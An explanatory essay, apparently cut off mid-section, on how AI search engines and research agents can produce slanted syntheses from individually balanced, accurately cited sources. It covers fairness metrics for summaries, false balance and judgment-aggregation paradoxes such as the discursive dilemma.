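# How an AI answer can be slanted when each of its sources is acceptable

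## Why checking each source does not check the answer

AI search engines, document summarizers and research agents all read several documents and write a single text in their place. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some of its search results, are one example. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links and leaves the reader to compare them, while generative search "retrieves and synthesizes information into new text" (*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, 2025). The new text links to its sources, but *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

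Most readers see little beyond the merged text. Developers commonly restrict which sources a system may use and check that each sentence matches the source it cites. Both safeguards are worth having, but an answer can pass both and still be heavily slanted, even when none of its sources is slanted at all.

### Terms

An answer is slanted when it leans in one direction along a named dimension, relative to a stated standard. The dimension may be political side, sentiment, or the kind of testimony the answer relies on, such as personal experience or official advice. The standard matters as much as the dimension, because calling an answer slanted means little until someone says what an unslanted answer would look like. Several formal measures of slant exist, and they can disagree about the same text.

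A composite output is a single text produced from several sources and judged as a whole. Its slant is emergent if none of those sources has that slant on its own.

Most composite outputs come from one of two techniques. In multi-document summarization, a program writes one summary of a set of documents on the same subject. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents for a question, and a language model uses them to answer it. Retrieval adds another step that can introduce a slant, because the system finds its own documents, while a summarizer is usually given them.

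The last term, framing, comes from the study of news. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", so that the text promotes one view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. His best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600 and offered a choice of two programs. When they said the first program would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they said 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22% did. Either wording would pass a fact check. *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023) points out that framing and political bias only partly overlap, since some framing has no political side and some political bias works by other means.

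### From question to answer

The process starts with a source pool, meaning all the acceptable documents the system could have used for a question. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page can appear as a supporting link in the company's AI answers if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary search with a snippet. That pool is very wide, and vetting narrows it by deciding which publishers count as acceptable. Anthropic, for instance, lets developers who use its web search tool supply a list of either allowed or blocked domains. Vetting of this kind applies to websites or sections of websites and does not judge individual articles.

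Next the system turns the question into searches. Google calls its version "query fan-out" and gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may then search for the best herbicides, for ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and for ways to prevent them. The choice of searches determines how the question is interpreted. If the model had searched only for herbicides, the answer would have recommended chemicals, however good each page was.

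Retrieval and ranking decide which documents the system fetches for a question (its retrieved set) and in what order. Ranking mostly rewards relevance, and Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that the documents in a retrieved set can all be highly relevant and all argue the same side.

Selection determines which retrieved material the model reads and uses, which may be very little. Given identical search results, the models in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of the time without opening a single page, relying on the short snippets in the results list. Research agents instead refine their searches as they read, as OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes for reasoning models. This is useful, but *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an early document in favour of a claim can lead an agent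 to search for more of the same, open more supporting results and stop before it meets the counterevidence. The agent has then read a skewed sample of what was available.

Summarizing involves choosing which statements to include, in what order, in whose words and with how much hedging. Some research agents do this in more than one stage. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one component writes the report from a plan and from one-page notes by other components, so it may be rewording text that has already been reworded.

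Citation is the last step, and it determines what the answer appears to rest on. A link is weak evidence that a page influenced the answer, so *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures how often a page is cited separately from how much it seems to shape the answer. Huang and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cite forums such as Reddit and Quora but take much less of their content from them than from the other sources they cite, so the list of links makes the text look more broadly sourced than it is.

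### Ten balanced articles

Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars that enter its centre, and an AI system has ten articles about the plan. Each article gives two arguments for the charge and two against. When a user asks about the plan, the system answers in four sentences, each citing a different article: buses would run faster (article 1), children near main roads would breathe cleaner air (article 4), the revenue would pay for a tram line (article 7), and ambulances would lose less time in traffic (article 9).

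All ten articles give equal room to both sides, so each passes a balance check. All four sentences in the answer restate what their cited articles say, so each passes a citation check. But the answer doesn't mention the cost to low-paid commuters or the trade that shops might lose, although all ten articles include objections. These omissions slant the answer even though no single article is slanted.

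Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, have measures for both properties. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source really supports the sentence. An answer to a debate question is one-sided if it lacks either statements for or statements against. On those definitions the answer about the car charge has a citation accuracy of 100% and is one-sided. Real systems show milder versions of the combination: in August 2025 the deep research mode of GPT-5 had the best citation accuracy of the research agents in the audit, at 79.1%, and was one-sided on 54.7% of the debate questions. (The one-sidedness measure is lenient, too, since a single token objection is enough to escape it.)

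Such an answer might come about through luck or through a fixed habit in the system. There are 91,390 ways to pick four sentences out of the forty arguments. Of these, 4,845 contain only arguments for the charge and another 4,845 only arguments against, so a system that picked blindly would be one-sided about one time in ten. Luck is the less worrying explanation, because over many questions it would favour each side equally often, while a fixed habit would not. Suppose all ten articles explain the aims of the plan before the objections, and the summarizer favours sentences near the top. It will then pick the arguments for the charge every time, even though no part of the system has a preference about cars. Newsrooms have a similar problem. Entman, in *Media framing biases and political power*, argues that coverage often favours one side despite journalists' best efforts, partly because of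 the decision rules they work by.

### What the two checks do establish

Source vetting keeps out fabricated sites and known propaganda, but vetting by publisher misses differences between articles from the same outlet. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained a language model on expert ratings and used it to score about a million political articles that some 100 US outlets published in 2019. Around 70% of the variation in slant lay within outlets. A list of approved newspapers therefore leaves most of the variation for later steps to select from. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Media Bias Detector*, similarly criticize commercial ratings that give each publisher one fixed position between left and right. Vetting each article would fix this, but it would not help with the car charge, where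 every article is already balanced.

Citation checking tests whether a cited document supports the sentence attached to it. This catches invented and distorted facts. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.6% of the citations it examined distorted their sources. But the check takes one sentence at a time. All 91,390 possible answers about the car charge would pass it, including those wholly for the charge, those wholly against it and those evenly split, so it cannot help to choose among them.

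A stricter test helps only to a limited extent. *eTracer* (2026) adds to the usual highlighting of source sentences that support a statement by also highlighting in red those that contradict it. This exposes an answer that quotes a source while ignoring contrary evidence in the same source. However, the objections to the car charge do not contradict the answer. Buses may well run faster and low-paid commuters may well also be worse off, so *eTracer* would not highlight any sentence in red.

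A slant can also pass these checks through emphasis, which is subtler than selection. An answer with two arguments on each side can state the benefits without qualification and put the objections in a clause that begins "although some shopkeepers fear". Entman criticized content analysts for adding up positive and negative statements as if all were equally prominent, and he distinguished including scattered opposing facts from challenging the dominant frame. Implication is even harder to catch. An answer might say, "The city introduced the charge in March. Shop takings fell in April." Each sentence may have a perfect citation, but together they suggest that the charge caused the fall. That suggestion has no citation, and a sentence-level check will miss it because no sentence states it.

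Xiao and colleagues extend the point to whole reports by research agents. They argue that a report's citation support, factual correctness and usefulness can all look satisfactory even when the agent has gathered one-sided evidence. Inspecting the report alone cannot reveal whether that happened, because the documents the agent never opened are not in it.

### Three origins of a lean

A slanted answer may result from biased sources, the model, or the way the system combined the sources, and each cause has a different remedy. The slant alone does not show that the system combined the sources badly.

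Yang and colleagues created the biased-source case on purpose. For 210 controversial questions, they added documents that were factually correct but argued one side. When the additions made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models they tested shifted toward that side. The slant was already in the added documents, and a model that follows its documents faithfully will pass it on. A check for one-sided documents could in principle find it.

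A model may also have a lean from training, and *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) suggests that such a lean can affect which evidence the model retrieves, so good documents may not keep it in check. In the study's experiment, a fact-checking system drafted hypothetical documents about a claim before retrieving evidence, and the researchers gave different versions of the system different leans. For one claim that they traced from start to finish, the versions retrieved partly different evidence, with more differences further down the list. The positively biased version gave the verdict "conflicting or cherry-picked evidence", while the negative and neutral versions correctly judged the claim false. One claim is enough to show that the effect can occur, but not to estimate its size.

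The wording of a question can produce what looks like this kind of lean. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode about the same debate with a "pro" wording and a "con" wording, it gave a one-sided answer each time, agreeing with the question. An auditor who tried only one wording might have reported a political bias.

The remaining possibility is that the slant comes from how the system combines its sources. A rule about length, position or relevance can favour one side of a dispute even though it takes no account of which side a source is on. Both search systems that Huang and colleagues tested for this drew disproportionately on longer sources. If a policy's supporters write at greater length than its opponents, answers from such a system will lean toward the supporters. Combining can also produce a slant that is not emergent in the strict sense. Given five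 articles wholly for the charge and five wholly against, a system might use only the five in favour. The answer would then be slanted despite the balanced pool, but the slant would already be present in the articles the system used.

The model's lean is hard to separate from the effect of combining the sources, because the model does much of the combining and may favour one side when it picks sentences. An experiment can partly separate them by moving the objections to the top of each of the ten articles. If the answer switches to four arguments against the charge, the slant came from where the arguments appeared in the articles. If the answer stays the same, a preference in the model becomes more likely, though another feature of the arguments, such as more confident wording, could also explain it. There will often be more than one cause. Yang and colleagues note that when the model's own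 tendency and the retrieved documents favour the same side, the stance of the answer may reflect both.

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) separated some of the steps in a live system. They put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, three times each. For questions from large communities, 89.6% of answer pairs were nearly identical when both runs retrieved the same sources, compared with one of 8,657 pairs when the sources differed. So the differences between runs came almost entirely from retrieval. Comparing runs would not reveal a constant slant in the writing step, because it would repeat in every run. The researchers found such a slant when they compared the answers with the comments behind them. The answers used much less first-person language.

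### When a new conclusion is legitimate

A sound answer can contain a claim that none of its sources contains. If one document reports that 100,000 cars a day entered the centre in 2024, and another reports 88,000 for 2025, it follows that traffic fell by 12%, though neither document states this. Several studies may also together settle a question that each is too small to settle alone. Drawing such conclusions is a large part of the reason to combine sources, and a rule against saying anything new would forbid it.

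An uneven answer is not always slanted. Haider and colleagues count "false equivalence", the even-handed presentation of plainly unequal views, as a framing bias that is hard to spot because it looks like neutrality. The ten articles contain equal numbers of arguments on each side, but those arguments may not be equally strong. If the objections to the car charge all rested on one discredited traffic study, an answer that gave them half its space would mislead. The four-sentence answer is slanted relative to the proportions in its sources, but whether those proportions are the right standard for the question has to be argued separately.

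## Standards for calling a synthesis slanted

The same answer can meet one standard for slant and fail another. Besides the proportions in the sources, researchers and editors use at least four other standards: an equal voice for each side, even use of each source, the weight of the evidence, and the judgment of someone who has read everything.

### Proportions and equal voice

Early research on fair summaries dealt with programs that copy selected posts whole, which makes it easy to count how many come from each group. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes proportional representation, under which each group of users has the same share of the summary as of the input. It also describes a looser version, modelled on a US test for hiring discrimination, that tolerates small shortfalls. It doesn't recommend any one standard, since different applications may need different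 ones.

Language models write new sentences, and one sentence may draw on several posts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave an early formal statement of the standards for such text in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. They measure the share of a text's words that belongs to each viewpoint, then compare the summary's shares with a target. Under ratio fairness, or proportional representation, the target is the shares in the sources. Under equal fairness, the target is 1/r for each of r viewpoints, whatever the sources contain. Users can also set their own target. A summary is unfair if any viewpoint falls too far below its target, which in the experiments meant below 80% of it.

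Suppose eight of the ten articles about the car charge now support it and two oppose it, all at equal length. A summary has five equally long sentences, four for the charge and one against. Supporters have 80% of the sources and 80% of the summary, so the summary meets ratio fairness exactly. Equal fairness sets a target of 50% for each side, with a tolerance that allows no less than 40%. Opponents have 20%, so the same summary fails.

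The two standards coincide when the sources divide evenly. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) uses equal representation because its dataset contains the same number of documents from each social group. When the sources divide unevenly, someone has to choose between the standards. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on ratio fairness because a summary is supposed to compress a text while keeping its distribution, but they add that this does not make ratio fairness more important than the alternatives. Yang and colleagues built equal voice into their system, which gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, whatever the balance in the pool.

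Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, avoid the choice by scoring the same news summaries on both standards and on neutral tone, meaning the share of sentences with neutral sentiment. Separate scores are more informative than a combined one. For equal fairness, a classifier labels each sentence left, centre or right, and the score is the gap between the largest and smallest shares. For ratio fairness, the classifier reads the whole summary, and its confidence in each label is used as that label's share. The ratio score therefore needs some care, because 70% confidence that a text leans left does not mean that 70% of the text leans left. Neutral tone is also a weak standard by itself, since all four sentences in favour of the car charge could be neutral in tone.

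Ratio fairness leaves two further choices open, and either can reverse a verdict. The first is which documents to take the proportions from. If a system retrieves twenty documents and cites five, its answer might match the proportions in the five but not the twenty, or in the twenty but not the whole source pool. The second is what to label. If an auditor labels whole articles, all ten of the original car-charge articles are "balanced", so no side can be underrepresented and the one-sided answer passes. The slant shows up only if the auditor labels arguments. This choice matters a great deal for emergent slant because, by definition, the sources themselves don't have it.

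### Even use of each source

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes two objections to proportional representation. The first is that it ignores redundancy. In the paper's example, 67% of a product's reviews are positive and mostly discuss two topics, while the 33% that are negative spread evenly over four. Suppose, similarly, that a hotel has twelve reviews: four praise the view, four praise the breakfast, and four each make a different complaint. A proportional summary of six sentences needs four positive sentences and two negative ones. It has to repeat itself because the guests praised only two things, and it has room for only two of the four complaints.

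The second objection is that counting sentences ignores phrases such as "most reviewers". A summary might read, "Most guests praised the view or the breakfast. A few had complaints." The reader learns the proportions correctly, but someone counting sentences would find one positive and one negative, and wrongly conclude that the summary overrepresents the complaints.

The alternative that Li and colleagues propose is to count how much of the summary each source supports. A language model first splits the summary into atomic claims, which are single statements that someone can check separately. A trained classifier then estimates the probability that a source entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. The average of these probabilities over all the claims is the source's coverage. (The name invites a misreading. Coverage in this sense is the share of the summary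 that the source supports, and a source full of points that the summary leaves out can still have high coverage.)

Equal Coverage measures how unevenly coverage is spread. Li and colleagues calculate it for groups of documents, such as positive and negative reviews. Huang and colleagues, in their *Answer Bubbles* audit of search systems, calculate it for individual sources. If c₁ to c_K are the coverages of K sources and c̄ is their average, then

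Equal Coverage = (|c₁ − c̄| + |c₂ − c̄| + … + |c_K − c̄|) / K

The score is the mean absolute deviation of the sources' coverages. If three sources have coverages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5. The deviations from it are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which average 0.2. A score of zero means the sources were used evenly, and higher scores are worse.

Equal Coverage deals with redundancy, but it can miss a slant like the one in the hotel example. Suppose a summary lists the view, the breakfast and the four complaints once each. Each review supports exactly one of these six claims, so every review has a coverage of one sixth and Equal Coverage is zero. Yet complaints make up two thirds of the summary, although two thirds of the guests liked the hotel. Saying that most guests liked it would correct the impression, but might worsen the score, because no single review entails a statement about most guests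 and a strict classifier would find no support for it.

The original car-charge answer presents a more basic difficulty. Equal Coverage can reveal that an answer relies too much on some sources, but it cannot detect a slant that comes from choosing among the statements inside balanced ones. If no two articles share an argument, each of the four cited articles supports one of the answer's four claims, for a coverage of 0.25, and the other six articles support none, so Equal Coverage is 0.12. An answer with two arguments for the charge and two against, taken from the same four articles, would also score 0.12. Grouping the articles by stance wouldn't help, because they all have the same stance.

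### Leans that cancel out

A single answer also can't show whether a system consistently leans one way. Li and colleagues describe two systems whose summaries are about equally uneven. One usually favours negative reviews, while the other favours negative and positive reviews equally often. Their average Equal Coverage may be the same, although only the first leans consistently.

Coverage Parity is meant to separate a consistent slant from imbalances that cancel out across summaries. It starts with the difference between each document's coverage and the average coverage of all the source documents for the same summary. It averages these signed differences for each document type across the whole set of summaries, then takes the mean of the absolute values of those averages over the types. The result is zero if each type's above-average and below-average coverage cancel out.

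Here are two answers from one system, each based on an article by supporters of a plan and an article by its opponents.

| Question | Coverage of supporters | Coverage of opponents | Equal Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cycle lane | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The average coverage in each answer is 0.5. Supporters are 0.3 above it in the first answer and 0.3 below it in the second, so their differences average zero. The opponents' differences also average zero, so Coverage Parity is zero even though each answer leans heavily to one side. A system whose coverages are always 0.55 for supporters and 0.45 for opponents scores 0.05 on both Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity. Its answers are much more even, but it does worse on Coverage Parity because its small lean always favors supporters.

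Equal Coverage is the relevant score for someone who asks a single question, because an opposite slant in somebody else's answer doesn't help them. Coverage Parity matters more to a developer or regulator, since a small constant lean across millions of answers could shift public opinion in a way that scattered errors would not. Yang and colleagues take the second view. They score each answer +1 if it supports a proposal, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral, and aim for an average of zero. They object to a system that presents one side across a whole set of questions, not to a single supportive answer.

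All such averages depend on what the labels mean. Suppose a system always takes the left-wing side, so it supports a carbon tax and opposes looser gun laws. These two answers average to zero if the labels are "support" and "oppose", but they add up if the labels are "left" and "right". An average of zero is therefore evidence of balance only on the dimension the auditor chose.

The mix of test questions also matters. Li and colleagues found that almost all the models they examined tended to overrepresent the majority sentiment in product reviews. A test set of mostly popular products could make such a model look biased toward praise, and one of mostly unpopular products toward complaints. Li and colleagues balanced their sample to prevent this.

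### False balance

Giving opposing views equal space can itself distort an answer. If nineteen good trials find that a drug does nothing and one finds that it works, an answer that gives each result half its space makes a nearly settled question look open. This is usually called false balance, and broadcasters have long had rules about it. *Broadcast Code Section 5*, from the UK broadcasting regulator Ofcom, requires "due impartiality" in news and says this does not mean "an equal division of time" for every view. An older version of the BBC's *Section 04 Impartiality* guidelines says that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus, but also warns that leaving out an important perspective may make the BBC look partial.

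Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, judges language models by the weight of the evidence. The test questions concern climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and the correct response is to state the consensus clearly or to correct a myth. In single exchanges, three small open models did not give false balance when a user expressed doubt, although Cheon had expected that they might. One of them, Llama, even asserted the consensus on climate change more often. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened when the user was sceptical, and its statements of climate facts weakened over five turns of pressure. Cheon tested only how models respond to a doubting user, and a system that has just retrieved ten articles from each side may behave differently.

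Ratio fairness gives each view space in proportion to its share of the sources. Those proportions measure how often people publish a view, and a false view can be published often. Suppose nineteen articles repeat a company's press release about its drug and the twentieth reports a large independent trial that found no benefit. Ratio fairness would give the trial 5% of the answer. Proportions are good evidence only to the extent that the sources looked into the matter separately and competently. That is often a poor assumption for news articles or web pages.

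Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, argues against the idea of false balance. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he quotes a 2002 draft of Wikipedia's policy, which told editors to represent all sides fairly and never to imply that any one of them is correct. The current policy asks editors to represent significant views from reliable sources "proportionately". Sanger replies that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that selects its sources first has already taken a side. He gives the origin of COVID-19 as one example, saying that Wikipedia's editors banned the laboratory-leak theory or labelled it a conspiracy theory, and that some of this continued after mainstream scientists began to discuss it seriously in 2021.

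Sanger's point about selection is good, and it applies to any AI system with a vetted pool. An answer can match the proportions of the pool perfectly and still carry over every bias in the vetting. The COVID-19 example also shows a real risk of relying on consensus, since editors may treat a question as settled too early. But his alternative has problems too. Sanger accepts that an encyclopedia cannot include every view, because "there are many cranks in the world", so he also needs a cut-off. He complains that people who warn of false balance ignore how common views are in the general population, but taking that into account would make popularity the standard again, measured among the public instead of in published sources. And on a question such as whether humans are warming the climate, an article that conceals which side the evidence favours leaves out the main thing a reader needs to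 know.

Much of this disagreement is easier to resolve if the question is split in two. Whether the car charge would reduce pollution is a matter of evidence, so the synthesis should follow the weight of the evidence. Whether cleaner air is worth the cost to low-paid commuters is partly a matter of values, which no traffic study can settle, so equal or proportional voice is a better fit. Some researchers already make a similar distinction. Cheon keeps value-laden questions out of the main results, and Yang and colleagues limit their equal-voice rule to questions that have no generally accepted answer and on which evidence supports more than one position.

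When experts are divided on a factual question or the evidence is changing, the weight of the evidence is probably the right standard in principle, but someone has to weigh it, and an auditor rarely has an established answer to check against. Cheon chose climate change as the main test case because its consensus is unusually well documented. Few of the questions people ask a search engine have a consensus documented that well.

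### A reader who has read everything

Under a standard based on the reader, an answer is slanted if people who read only the answer would reach a different conclusion from people who read all the sources. Order, emphasis and implication then matter to the extent that they change what people believe. The answer that puts "The city introduced the charge in March" next to "Shop takings fell in April" could be slanted under this standard, though not under any of the counting standards.

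Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, argue that the earlier standards protect the people who wrote the posts and neglect the people who read the summary. They gave six annotators 50 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election and 50 about the MeToo movement. The annotators, who did not know who had written the tweets, listed every distinct opinion and then rated the fairness of several summaries. Depending on the topic, their ratings tracked how well a summary represented either the groups of authors or the opinions. This suggests that a single formula may not match readers' sense of fairness. Li and colleagues used a similar procedure to compare formulas, and their annotators agreed with Equal Coverage over proportional representation on 17 of 25 summaries where the two gave different results.

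Both studies asked people whether a summary was fair, which is only a stand-in for comparing the conclusions they would draw. Reading everything is also slow. Li and colleagues tested product reviews partly because each set had only eight short ones, whereas a research agent may read dozens of long documents. The reader standard also doesn't correct for a skewed pool of sources. Someone who carefully reads nineteen copies of a press release and one independent trial may well end up believing the press release, and an answer that leaves its readers with the same belief would pass.

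## How combining judgments can yield a conclusion every source rejects

The standards so far compare an answer with views that somebody holds. But a rule for combining sources can produce a view that nobody holds, even if the rule treats all sources equally and every source reasons correctly. Judgment aggregation, a field between logic and voting theory, studies when this happens.

The field represents each participant by a judgment set, the list of propositions that the participant accepts or rejects. The participants are usually judges, committee members or experts, but they can also be documents. One example in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) uses online sources of hotel reviews. Here, a document accepts a proposition if it asserts or plainly implies it.

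### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. List and Pettit (2002) build their theory on it in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
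|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly. If they vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one, but if they vote separately on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and then apply the law to the results, the defendant is liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because legal doctrine connects the three questions.

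List and Pettit point out that any group that votes on logically connected propositions can face the same problem, even without a legal doctrine. The general problem is called the discursive dilemma. The group can follow its members' votes on every proposition or keep its overall view consistent, but it can't count on doing both. This happens because different people make up the two majorities. Judges 1 and 3 find a valid contract, judges 2 and 3 find a breach, and only judge 3 belongs to both majorities.

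### Three drug reviews

When a group judges three conditions, there may be no one who is in the majority on all three. List and Pettit give the example of employees voting on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A research agent could face the same pattern when it reads three reviews of a new drug. All three reviews use the standard that doctors should use the drug if and only if it works, is safe and is reasonably priced.

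| | Works? | Safe? | Reasonable price? | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Review 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the agent settles each condition by majority and then applies the agreed rule, it will write that the drug works, is safe and has a reasonable price, so doctors should use it. The agent can cite two reviews for each condition and all three for the rule. Yet every review advises against the drug, so the answer's slant comes from none of them and is emergent in the strict sense.

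The recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, though. If the reviews are equally well informed about all three conditions, perhaps each has simply made one mistake, since the other two contradict its objection. The reviews agree on the verdict, but any two of them disagree about two of the three conditions. Economists worry about a related problem, which they call spurious unanimity. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe people whose differing tastes and beliefs cancel out, so that they all favour the same option on conflicting grounds. Kurata and Nakamura look for rules that don't have to respect such agreement.

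On the other hand, the one dissenting review may be the most thorough. If review 2 followed patients for five years and the others followed them for six weeks, a two-to-one vote is a bad way to settle whether the drug is safe. A claim-by-claim majority can't distinguish these cases. Even if the recommendation is correct, a reader would want to know that all three reviews concluded against it.

### How often the majorities conflict

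With two premises, a source can accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither, which determines its view of the conclusion. Three sources have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of views, or profiles. A paradox occurs when a majority accepts each premise but at most one source accepts both. This requires one source to accept both premises, another only the first, and the third only the second. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such profiles, so if all 64 are equally likely, the chance of a paradox is 6 in 64, or about 9%.

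This figure understates the problem because in most of the 64 profiles at least one premise fails, so the system would not endorse the conclusion. Both premises win a majority in only 16 profiles, and 6 of those 16 are paradoxes. With three premises there are 512 profiles, and all three premises win a majority in 64 of them. Most sources reject the conclusion in 42 of those 64, including 6 in which every source does, as in the drug example. So when claim-by-claim majority voting yields a conclusion that depends on three conditions, the odds are about two to one that most of the sources rejected it.

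All of this assumes that sources are like coin tosses, which they aren't. Under that assumption, the chance of a two-premise paradox rises from about 15% with five sources towards 25% as more are added. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2014) instead models agents who hold whole theories, each of which rules out some possible states of the world, and who average their views with those of like-minded agents. In this model, by contrast, an agent ends up with an inconsistent theory in fewer than 2% of updates, and the figure shrinks as the group grows.

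Competent sources also make contradictions less likely. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that contradictions become ever rarer as a group grows if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong on every yes-or-no question. The majority's answers then converge on the truth, which is consistent. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Nobody seems to have estimated how often real sets of documents have the pattern of the drug reviews.

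### What the theorems rule out

List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with another rule won't solve this problem if the new rule meets three conditions.

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, provided that each source's own judgment set is in good logical order.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the sources swap judgment sets, so no source has special weight.
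- Systematicity: the result on a proposition depends only on which sources accept that proposition, and the same pattern of support has the same effect everywhere. If two sources out of three are enough for "the drug is safe", they are also enough for "the drug is not safe" and for "doctors should use it".

The output must also be complete, so for every proposition on the list it accepts either the proposition or its negation. It must be consistent, so it never accepts both. And it must be deductively closed, so it accepts anything on the list that follows from what it has accepted. If the list contains P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q", no rule can satisfy these requirements and the earlier ones together.

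The proof starts from the court case, where the propositions "valid contract", "breach" and "not both" each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the rule must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", which entails "valid contract", a proposition it did not accept. The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge says yes to both questions and the other says no to both, since each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. If the number of judges is even, and half accept "both" while half reject it, the rule must accept "both" and its negation together or accept neither.

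Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, because it requires the same support for a claim about price as for a claim about safety. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, weaken it to independence, under which the result on each proposition depends only on which sources accept that proposition, but different propositions may have different thresholds. They also drop anonymity and add the mild requirement that the output accept anything all the sources accept. If the propositions are closely enough connected, the only rule left is a dictatorship, in which the output always copies one fixed source.

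Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting covers a special case of combining judgments, in which the judgments are rankings. If three reviewers each rank three phones, a majority can prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. Arrow proved that no reasonable method of combining rankings avoids such problems unless one person's ranking always decides the result.

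"Closely enough connected" has a technical meaning with two main requirements. First, some group of three or more propositions must be jointly inconsistent, but removing any one of them must make the rest consistent. A related condition must hold for negating an even number of propositions in such a group. Second, a chain of conditional entailments must lead from every proposition to every other. Rankings of three or more options meet both requirements, but the court's short list does not meet the second.

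So the court can use rules other than dictatorship, but not many. According to *Classification aggregation* (2026), every rule for P, Q and "P and Q" that decides each issue separately and respects unanimity is an oligarchy, meaning that it accepts a proposition if every member of some fixed group accepts it and otherwise rejects it. If the group is all three drug reviews, the answer is that the drug doesn't work, isn't safe and costs too much. This answer is consistent, but two of the three reviews disagree with each part of it.

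The proof of the dictatorship theorem relies on winning coalitions. A set of sources is a winning coalition if its support is enough for the output to accept a proposition that all the other sources reject. Because chains of entailment connect the propositions, a coalition that wins on one of them wins on all. Suppose reviews 1 and 2 form a winning coalition, and so do reviews 2 and 3. If only reviews 1 and 2 accept P, and only reviews 2 and 3 accept Q, the output accepts both P and Q, so it must also accept "P and Q". Only review 2 accepts that conjunction, so review 2 is a winning coalition by itself. In general, the overlap of two winning coalitions always wins, and completeness means that either a coalition or everyone outside it must win. Together these facts imply that one source belongs to every winning coalition, and that source is the dictator.

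### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting can produce a contradiction only when three or more propositions are logically connected. Any two majorities among the same sources share at least one source. That source is consistent and accepts both propositions, so the two can't contradict each other. Three majorities may have no source in common, as in the drug reviews.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives an exact test for when majority voting can produce an inconsistent result. Majority voting is always consistent if the rules connecting the propositions are equivalent to a set of rules that each involve at most two propositions. Otherwise, it can be inconsistent. For example, it stays consistent under the rule "If the drug is safe for children, it is safe for adults", which involves two propositions, but can fail under "If the drug works and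 is safe, doctors should use it", which involves three.

Even then, majority voting is consistent if an odd number of sources can be arranged from left to right as List and Pettit describe, so that for every proposition, the sources that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. The majority's judgments are then the same as those of the middle source. Commentary on a familiar political issue may come close to this arrangement. The drug reviews can't be arranged this way, because whichever review goes in the middle rejects a condition that the reviews on both sides accept.

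### Ostrogorski's paradox

In the drug example, the conclusion fails if any one condition fails. Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski, does not require such a strict rule. Suppose five newspapers publish editorials about the car charge. Each considers traffic, air quality and local shops, and supports the charge if it judges the charge beneficial on at least two of the three.

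| | Traffic | Air quality | Shops | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial 1 | for | against | against | against |
| Editorial 2 | against | for | against | against |
| Editorial 3 | against | against | for | against |
| Editorial 4 | for | for | for | for |
| Editorial 5 | for | for | for | for |
| Majority | for | for | for | against |

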